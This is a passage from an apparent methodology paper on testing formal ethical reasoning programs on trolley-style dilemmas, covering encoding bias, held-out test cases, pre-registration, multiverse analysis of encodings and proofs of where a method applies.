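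Experience with laws suggests that people encoding the same dilemma will often disagree. Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of an hour-long drive and asked each to independently write a program to enforce the speed limit. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Encoders of a moral dilemma also have to decide what counts as a harm, which is less clear-cut than a numerical speed limit.

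Experts may disagree even after discussion. For their survey of machine ethics, Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist decide which type of ethical theory each system implemented. After several rounds of discussion, they still disagreed about four papers. Encoders may disagree more often, because writing a causal model is harder than choosing a category and the protocol doesn't let them discuss the test cases.

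### Leaving the encoding to software

If people can't be trusted to encode dilemmas without bias, a program might do it. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) tried this in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* with MoralDM, a program that models how people decide moral dilemmas. MoralDM treats some values, such as human life, as sacred, and it often prefers inaction to an act that would violate one. In one scenario, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 would die in the first camp. Participants in the original psychological study tended not to divert it.

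Dehghani and colleagues wanted to reduce "tailorability", the possibility that researchers choose a representation because it makes a particular example work. They therefore turned each story into logic with language software that several other projects shared, and used a large knowledge base that an outside company had built.

This removed only some of their freedom. The software was semi-automatic and worked only on stories that someone had reworded in simplified English. The simplified famine story includes a statement that the order to divert the convoy will cause the 100 deaths. The software turns such statements into causal links, so whoever rewords a story can add or remove a link. In the second experiment, the software could not translate 8 of the 12 scenarios, and the researchers encoded those by hand.

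MoralDM matched people's choices in all 8 scenarios of the first experiment and in 11 of the 12 in the second, but a program following one fixed rule could have done as well in each. In the first experiment, people always chose the option with the lower total utility, so a program that always did so would also have scored 8 out of 8. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), a later study from the same laboratory, mentions that "do nothing" was always the right answer in the available dilemmas other than the eight it used. If those dilemmas include the 12 scenarios of the second experiment, a program that always did nothing would have scored 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM.

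Automatic encoding also leaves the rule's free parameters in place. MoralDM rejects diverting the convoy because it classifies the two options' totals, 900 and −900, as close. According to the published formula, A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|), where k is between 0 and 1. The difference here is 1,800 and the right-hand side is at most 900, so no permitted value of k makes the totals close. The program presumably computes something else, which is why the protocol fixes the code as well as the written rule.

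Language models can now encode stories in logic without needing simplified English. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used one to extract dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels as training material for another model. For each dilemma, the first model wrote a premise and two duties as logical formulae. A solver then checked that each duty was compatible with the premise but that all three could not hold together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

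De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the solver could not check whether the formulae fitted the novel. The prompt also included an instruction to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, and a suggestion to write one as X and the other as not-X. Any such pair passes if the premise is consistent and leaves X open, even if X is unrelated to the novel, such as "wear a blue hat". The prompt therefore revealed the result the encodings were supposed to produce, which put the model in the position of a designer who knows the expected verdict.

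The prompt's own example would fail the test. In it, a man steals bread for a starving child, and the premise already states that the bread is stolen, which contradicts the duty not to steal. Deleting that statement fixes the problem, but an encoder that imitates the example may repeat the mistake.

Using a language model as the encoder thus moves much of the designer's freedom into the prompt and its examples. The model's training data can also bias the encoding, since they probably include many discussions of trolley problems. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of the eight models endorsed throwing the switch and six rejected pushing the man. A model that has learned the usual verdicts is not blind to them when it encodes these cases, and it may also recognise the doctrine from the format of the encoding.

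Software encoders are still faster and cheaper to test than people, because an organiser can run several models on hundreds of stories, reword the prompt, and count how often the verdict changes. But stable encodings could all contain the same mistake. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to argue about their dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%, while its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. These figures measure the model's judgments, not its encodings, though encodings could also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

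### Unseen by the program but not by its designers

A case can be new to a program even if its designers know it well. MoralDM also reasons by analogy, comparing a dilemma with ones it has already solved and copying the decision. To test this part, Dehghani and colleagues took the eight scenarios from the first experiment, gave the program every possible subset of one to seven as solved cases, and tested it on the rest. The share of correct answers rose with the number of solved scenarios, while the share of wrong ones stayed between 18% and 25%.

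Blass and Forbus ran a harder version with four matched pairs of trolley-like cases. In one pair, a bomb threatens nine guests in a restaurant. In one story, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, and in the other, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb. Most people accept the first act and reject the second, but the stories share most of their words, so a program that relies on surface similarity will copy the wrong decision. Their best method, which merged similar solved cases into generalisations, solved each of the eight cases after learning from the other seven.

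The researchers, however, could see all eight cases, and they adjusted the encodings slightly by hand, for example to state that the passengers die when a trolley hits their bus. Before the program looked for analogies, fixed rules determined whether the harm was a means or a side effect, which separates the acceptable acts from the unacceptable ones in these pairs. The program also rejected any analogy that contradicted the facts it had worked out. As Blass and Forbus point out, it could give the right answer or no answer, but never a wrong one. The experiment shows that the program can find a relevant precedent once it knows what the means is, but does not test whether it can identify the means in a story that somebody else has written and encoded.

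Each experiment produces 1,016 test decisions because it tests each of the eight cases with many different selections of the others. The sample is still only eight cases, so the very small p-values that Blass and Forbus report, many below 0.0001, can't be used to predict how the program would do on a ninth. They call their results preliminary, partly because they had so few test cases, all about double effect.

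### Finding enough new cases

Besides doubting that ethicists have enough good data to set some aside, Powers finds it unclear how they would choose what to hold back.

A designer who takes the rule from the doctrine of double effect needs only a few practice cases to develop the conventions, so holding back the rest does less harm than it would in statistics, where it leaves fewer measurements for fitting the curve. The test cases can also be new. For a care robot, the organiser could draw them at random from a record of the decisions that care workers faced last year. The sample-size bounds on the reasoner's error rate would then be meaningful, because the cases would come from a known population.

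If no such record exists, case writers can work from a short recipe. Powers teaches students about Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge, and small groups given five minutes to invent their own almost always succeed. Writers who have never heard of the doctrine could probably do as well with a recipe such as "an act that helps several people and harms one". But the choice of recipe can favour the program, so the designer should not write it.

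Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, generated cases from causal templates. Each template varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details of 50 stories with eight versions each, giving 400 test items. The researchers had 100 people judge versions of ten stories. On average, people found the act less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Avoidability made the larger difference (0.24 against 0.09 in the researchers' estimates), so a test suite that varies only whether the harm is a means or a side effect would miss a factor that matters to people's judgments.

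Labels from a template can be wrong. GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects, so Fränken and colleagues had people supervise that stage, but some labels are still questionable. In one story, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which deprives residents of it for a while and disappoints them. The template labels this harm a means to better facilities, but the builders need the park empty whether or not residents are disappointed. If an encoder uses separate variables for the closure and the disappointment, only the closure is a means under HERA's but-for test. Whether the doctrine forbids the renovation then depends on whether the closure counts as a harm in itself, which is the problem of closeness again. A tester should therefore give blind encoders the story without the template and compare their models with the template.

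Writing the stories takes less work than encoding them. To bring the upper bound on its error rate down to 5%, a reasoner has to pass 59 independent cases without a failure, and with two encoders per case that means 118 models. This is a lot of work for a small research group, but not unreasonable for a company that wants to put the reasoner into a care home.

### Recognising a wrong verdict

Powers's other doubt is harder to answer. If a moral model gives an unexpected verdict on a new case, either the verdict or the expectation may be wrong. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss three possible sources of correct answers, and each has problems. Ordinary people within one country can be evenly divided, as Americans are about abortion. Experts in ethics also disagree about fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality; most lies, for example, are legal.

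The right standard depends on what the designer claims. If the designer claims that the program follows the doctrine of double effect, the panel should consist of people who understand the doctrine, whether or not they accept it. If the claim is that the program decides as a hospital's ethics committee would, the panel should be that committee. Panel members will disagree on some stories, so the organiser can set a minimum level of agreement in advance, say 80%, and report the stories below it separately. If the designer claims that the verdicts are morally correct, Powers's doubt still applies, because a held-out test can only compare the program with people's judgments.

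A designer can avoid disputed verdicts by predicting something else, such as how hard people find a dilemma. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) used HERA models to do this in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*. They predicted that dilemmas would feel harder when HERA's utilitarian and Pareto principles conflict. The principles conflict in the switch case, where the utilitarian principle requires acting but the Pareto principle also permits refraining. In the boat case, both require throwing the biggest passenger overboard. In a third dilemma, which has the same equations as the switch case, doctors can save a woman's unborn triplets only by a treatment that kills her.

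Sixty people recruited online compared the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder one:

| Pair | Choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets or switch | 30 to 30 | No difference |
| Triplets or boat | 38 to 22 | Triplets harder |
| Switch or boat | 44 to 16 | Switch harder |

The results fit the predictions, but the evidence is modest. An exact two-sided test of the 38 to 22 split gives a p-value of about 0.052, slightly above the 0.05 that Kuhnert and colleagues report. They tested only one dilemma without a conflict, the boat, although they had encoded another about a hijacked plane, so something else about the boat story could explain the difference. Participants were also told to aim to save lives, which may have made the boat case easier.

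Even so, a second quantity, the difficulty of the dilemma, can help to choose between encodings without relying on the expected verdict. If the boat model has separate variables for the two ways the biggest passenger can die, throwing him overboard no longer dominates, and the two principles conflict in the boat case as well. If such conflicts are what make a dilemma hard, the boat case should feel about as hard as the switch, and the 44 to 16 split counts against that model. The split is not evidence for or against the doctrine of double effect, because the prediction did not use that doctrine.

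### Reusing a held-out set

A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Once designers have seen which cases failed and changed a convention to fix them, those cases become part of the known suite. This happens even if the organiser reveals only the total score, because designers will keep the changes that raise it. Suppose the set has ten cases and each version of a program is no better than tossing a coin. A single version has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. If the designers submit ten unrelated versions and report the best, the chance that it gets at least eight right is about 43%.

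Research groups often reuse cases to compare a new program with an old one. Blass and Forbus report that their improved method outperformed the 2008 version of MoralDM, which had been at most 75% accurate on the same eight cases. By then, the laboratory had known the answers for years. The cases may also have differed. Dehghani and colleagues write that people chose the option with lower total utility in all eight of theirs, whereas most people accept throwing the bomb onto the patio, which kills one person and saves nine.

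An organiser can make held-out cases last longer by collecting more than one test needs. For example, the organiser could split 60 cases into three sealed batches of 20 and test each new version of the program on a batch its designers have never seen. To compare two versions fairly, the organiser can run both on the new batch, provided that the encodings suit both. Publishing a batch after its test lets other researchers check the encodings, but future language models may then be trained on the cases and their verdicts. A published batch can still be used for practice or regression testing.

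## Pre-registration and reporting every defensible encoding

To pre-register a test, the designer publishes a dated record of the rule, the encoding conventions, the cases and the scoring before running the program. This limits what the designer may change afterwards, which matters even with held-out cases, because a designer who has never seen them may still revise a convention once the results are in. Holding cases out is still needed to limit what the designer knows, since a designer who has registered every convention may have known all the cases for years.

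### How undisclosed choices inflate success

The case for pre-registration comes largely from psychology, where researchers also make many choices on the way to a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments on random data that contained no real effect. A test at the usual threshold should find a false effect in 5% of them. The rate rose when the simulated researcher could make some ordinary choices and report whichever result was significant:

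| Choice open to the researcher | False effects found |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants to each group of 20 after a first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. According to their birth dates, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040). The short report left out a third song, ten other questions, and the researchers' checks of the result after roughly every ten participants. It included only an analysis that adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

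Simmons and colleagues recommend that researchers list every variable and condition, and report the results without their exclusions and adjustments. They doubt that publishing the data is enough, because few readers will rerun the analyses. Publishing the code of a formal ethical reasoner is not enough either, because the repository usually omits the encodings that the designer tried and rejected.

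Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have this problem without trying a second analysis. They write T(y; φ) for a test of the data y when the researcher fixed the choices φ in advance, and T(y; φ(y)) when the choices depend on the data. In the second case, the researcher runs a single analysis that seems the only sensible one, but would have run a different one on different data.

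Gelman and Loken compare two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. They accept that the first team was not searching for a significant result. But if the remaining days had not fitted its hypothesis, the team could have switched to the second definition and truthfully said it was following the literature.

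For an ethical reasoner, the expected verdict takes the place of y. A designer may write only one encoding of the footbridge case and score the collision as a harm. If the designer would have scored it as neutral had the expected verdict been "permissible", the encoding depends on the expected verdict, so a match between the reasoner's output and that verdict is weak evidence for the rule.

### A registration for a double-effect reasoner

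A registration for a program that applies HERA's version of the doctrine could contain these entries:

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In cases where one act helps several people and harms one, the program gives the verdict that most people give. |
| Variables | Use one variable for each event in the story. If an event affects several people or objects, use one for each of them. |
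| Means | An event is a means to a good effect if preventing the event also prevents the effect (the but-for test). |
| Harms | Count deaths and any injuries that the story states. Being hit by a vehicle always counts as an injury, but danger and fear do not. |
| Utilities and threshold | Each death or injury scores −1, each life saved 1, and everything else 0. The sum must be greater than 0. |
| Intentions | The agent intends the act and any goal that the act causes. The only goal is the survival of the people in danger. |
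| Cases | Outside writers supply 20 new cases after the registration date. The switch and footbridge cases also run, with a separate score. |
| Expected verdicts | A panel of 50 people judges each case, and an organiser keeps the answers until the run. |
| Scoring | Each match with the majority scores one point. The report also gives the score of a rule that only counts lives. |
| Ties | A sum of exactly 0 means "forbidden". If less than 60% of the panel agree on a case, the report lists it without a score. |
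| Failed encodings | A case that nobody can encode counts as a failure, as does one on which two encoders' models lead to different verdicts. |
| Changes | The report dates and explains every change, and gives the results before and after it. |

Suppose one of the new cases is a variant of the footbridge dilemma. A man stands on a trapdoor above the track with a rucksack full of scrap iron strapped to his back. A bystander can open the trapdoor with a lever. If the bystander does, the man falls onto the track, the trolley hits him and the rucksack, and the weight of the iron stops the trolley before it reaches five people. The man dies, and his body alone would not have stopped the trolley.

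With a₁ for opening the trapdoor, the registered rules give these equations:

- o := a₁ (the man falls onto the track)
- b := o (the rucksack falls with him)
- h := o (the trolley hits the man)
- r := b (the trolley hits the rucksack)
- d := h (the man dies)
- f := ¬r (the five die)

The collision with the man and his death each score −1, and the survival of the five scores 5. The fall scores 0 because the story mentions no injury from it. If an intervention makes h false, the trolley still hits the rucksack and stops, so the collision with the man is a side effect. The utilities sum to 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and HERA permits the bystander to open the trapdoor.

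If 80% of the panel forbid the act, the program has failed on this case. Without a registration, the designer might then merge h and r into one event, on the reasonable ground that the trolley hits the man and his rucksack at the same moment. The merged event is harmful and the rescue depends on it, so HERA now forbids the act, as most of the panel do.

A designer who has registered the rule about separate variables can still publish the merged model, but only as a revision that needs new test cases. The bystander needs the man to fall, so Quinn's version of the doctrine would probably forbid opening the trapdoor. The designer might therefore conclude from the failure that HERA's test for means is too narrow.

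### Experience with registering models

Many psychologists have now used pre-registration. In a 2021 survey cited in a lecture by Lakens (2025), about 62% of 288 researchers said they had done so. They saw better planning and transparency as its main benefits and time as the main barrier.

People who build computational models have been more divided. *Don't Interfere with my Art* reports on a conference of experimental psychologists where some speakers suggested that exploratory model building gains little or nothing from pre-registration. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a developer of models of learning and reasoning writes that pre-registration gives them the most trouble when it is used to show other people what a researcher did and knew at each stage.

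These reservations mostly concern building a model, which a designer does not have to register. The designer of an ethical reasoner can experiment with the trolley cases until the conventions are settled, and register only the test that follows. Registration is also possible when the model is complicated. In 2021 Sophia Crüwell and Nathan Evans published a registration template for studies that use a cognitive model as a measuring instrument.

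Machine learning researchers have tried registration on a smaller scale. In 2020 a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reviewed proposals before their authors had run the experiments. In 2023 Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a short preregistration template for predictive models, intended to prevent data-dependent choices and accidental reuse of test data. Both problems can also arise when testing a formal ethical reasoner on held-out dilemmas.

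In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers register every analysis they consider defensible and how they chose those analyses. They report that such registrations are becoming more common, although there are still few templates. A designer could follow this advice by registering several encodings of each case when there is no good reason to prefer one.

### Objections to pre-registration

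Pre-registration doesn't remove a designer's prior knowledge of the trolley problem. Gelman and Loken describe the same problem in their own work on elections and public opinion, where many people have already studied the data. They think it would be "close to meaningless" to register an analysis of data they know so well.

Designers can use the known cases to build the program, then register a test on new ones. Gelman and Loken recommend a similar sequence for psychology, an exploratory study followed by a registered replication. In their example, Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a strong relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. They estimated that a replication had a more than 99% chance of finding it, but the replication failed, with a p-value of 0.59.

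Registering the known cases also has some value, because it stops the designer from dropping the loop case after the program fails on it. But nobody can check whether the designer ran the program privately before registering.

Another objection is that a vague registration still lets the designer choose the encoding. According to *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), stating a hypothesis in advance can even encourage researchers to construct their data to confirm it. Suppose the registration said only that "serious injuries" count as harms. After the run, the designer could decide whether the man's fall onto the track was a serious injury, and choose the answer that produces the panel's verdict. If the fall scores −1, it is a harmful means, because the rucksack would not have reached the track without it, so HERA forbids opening the trapdoor.

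A trial with blind encoders on practice cases can reveal such gaps before the designer publishes the registration. No set of conventions will anticipate every story, so the registration should also specify how to score the remaining disputes. Otherwise the designer could settle them after seeing the results.

Aba Szollosi and colleagues make a deeper objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They argue that how much we can learn from a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory. If the model represents it poorly, better statistical technique does little to improve the theory. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

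The connection between the doctrine of double effect and a causal model is weak because the problem of closeness remains unsolved. Pre-registering one answer to that problem does not make the answer correct.

Defenders of pre-registration concede much of this. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, agrees with almost all of its main arguments but defends pre-registration as a practical tool against bias. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) calls pre-registration harm reduction. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues argue that it reduces flexibility researchers would otherwise miss, and so makes clearer which parts of a study they had planned.

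This more modest benefit is enough to justify registering tests of ethical reasoners. A registered test can show that a particular formulation of a doctrine fails, which helps anyone trying to improve it, though it cannot repair a bad one. In the rucksack case, merging two variables would have hidden the failure.

### Running every defensible encoding

Pre-registration fixes one choice wherever several are defensible, and that choice may still be arbitrary. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that a registered result still comes from one combination of choices. They propose running the analysis with every reasonable combination and reporting all the results.

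They demonstrate this on the study that compared days 7–14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17–25. The study had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for five choices, such as which days count as fertile and whom to exclude. After they removed inconsistent combinations, 120 versions of the data remained for the first experiment and 210 for the second. The effect on religiosity was significant in only 7 of the 120 versions and 88 of the 210.

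The analysis also showed that much of the variation came from whether researchers classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single or as in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues suggest wording that answer option more precisely in future studies, which would reduce the number of versions to 40 for the first study and 70 for the second.

A designer can treat encodings in the same way. In the rucksack case, suppose that three choices are open:

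- Collision: one variable for the trolley hitting the man and his rucksack, or a separate variable for each.
- Being hit: neutral apart from the death that follows (0), or a harm in itself (−1).
- The fall: neutral (0) or a harm (−1).

The table gives HERA's verdicts for all eight combinations, with the other registered values unchanged. The last column gives its verdicts under the same conventions for the ordinary footbridge case, where the man has no rucksack and his body stops the trolley.

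| Encoding | Collision variables | Being hit | Fall | Opening the trapdoor | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 0 | 0 | Permissible | Permissible |
| 2 | One | 0 | −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | One | −1 | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4 | One | −1 | −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 5 | Two | 0 | 0 | Permissible | Permissible |
| 6 | Two | 0 | −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 7 | Two | −1 | 0 | Permissible | Forbidden |
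| 8 | Two | −1 | −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Five of the eight encodings forbid opening the trapdoor, and six forbid the push. Encoding 7, which follows the registration, gives the usual verdict on the push but permits opening the trapdoor. Matching the usual verdict on the push therefore does not determine the verdict on the trapdoor variant. No encoding forbids the trapdoor while permitting the push, so these conventions cannot produce all four combinations of verdicts, which means they cannot shatter the pair.

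The utility assigned to the fall affects the verdict on the trapdoor most. Changing it while the other two choices stay fixed changes the verdict in three of the four possible comparisons, while changing either of the other choices does so in only one. The story's writer can settle whether the fall harms the man by adding a sentence. Three of the four remaining encodings permit the act if he lands unhurt, and all four forbid it if he breaks his leg.

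Short and colleagues warn that a result does not become more likely to be true by appearing in more of the analyses, so 62.5% should not be read as the probability that the act is forbidden. They also advise researchers to check whether combinations of choices make sense together. Encodings 2 and 6 count a fall as a harm but being hit by a trolley as neutral, which is hard to defend. Without them, three encodings permit opening the trapdoor and three forbid it, although nothing about the case has changed.

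Short and colleagues also separate defensible analyses from equivalent ones. Two defensible analyses may answer different questions, and researchers should not then treat them as interchangeable. The encodings in the table are not equivalent, because they represent different views of what the doctrine forbids. If only death counts as a harm, encodings 1 and 5 apply, and both permit opening the trapdoor. If the collision and the fall also count, encodings 4 and 8 apply, and both forbid it. Each view gives a stable verdict, so an overall percentage makes a disagreement about the doctrine look like uncertainty about how to model the case.

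Deciding which encodings are defensible is also subjective, as Steegen and colleagues admit. A designer could leave out the encodings that give unwelcome verdicts or add several near-copies of a favourable one. Registering the list before the run makes this harder, and so does inviting a critic of the doctrine to add encodings.

Ten two-way choices produce 1,024 encodings. A program that takes one second per encoding would run them all in about 17 minutes, but people would need much longer to check that every combination makes sense.

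### Proving where a method works

A proof can sometimes cover all the cases a program might meet, which running more encodings or more cases never does. Erik Sandewall gave such proofs for logics of action in his book *Features and Fluents* (1994). He first defined how a world develops when an agent acts in it, without relying on any of the logics he wanted to assess. This definition determines which interpretations of a story are intended.

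Sandewall then sorted stories into classes, for example by whether an action can have several possible results. A logic's range of applicability is the class of stories for which it selects exactly the intended interpretations. He proved one method correct for a broad class of stories that describe every action accurately and in which things otherwise stay as they are. The class allows actions with uncertain results, but not actions that overlap in time.

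One can prove something similar about HERA's test for means in models where each consequence depends on exactly one other variable, so that every equation has the form c := x or c := ¬x. Changing an event in such a model changes everything downstream of it and nothing else, so an event is a but-for cause of a good effect exactly when it lies on the chain from the act to that effect.

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same answer in these models, because holding other variables fixed cannot connect events on separate branches. So the choice of definition cannot affect a verdict on any model in the class, however many events the model contains. The class includes HERA's switch model and the model of the rucksack case with separate collisions. It excludes the overloaded boat, where the man dies if the crew throws him overboard or if the boat sinks. The two definitions disagree in that case.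 A designer could register this class as the models for which the definition of a cause is not a free parameter.

Designers can also prove that their encodings respect a stated value. Dennis and colleagues use model checking, which searches every state a program can reach, to verify that changes of context in JUNO preserve the values its users consider most important. Such a proof covers situations nobody thought to test, if the formal model includes them.

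All of these proofs start from a formal model, so they cannot establish that an encoder was right to give each event a single cause, or that a fall is not a harm. Sandewall could say which interpretations were intended because people agree about how guns and parked cars behave. Ethics has no comparable agreement about which verdicts are correct. A proof can establish that a program follows a precise version of the doctrine in every model of a certain class. But no theorem about the program can predict what a hospital's ethics committee would decide, so if the committee's decisions are the standard, the designer has to ask it about new cases.
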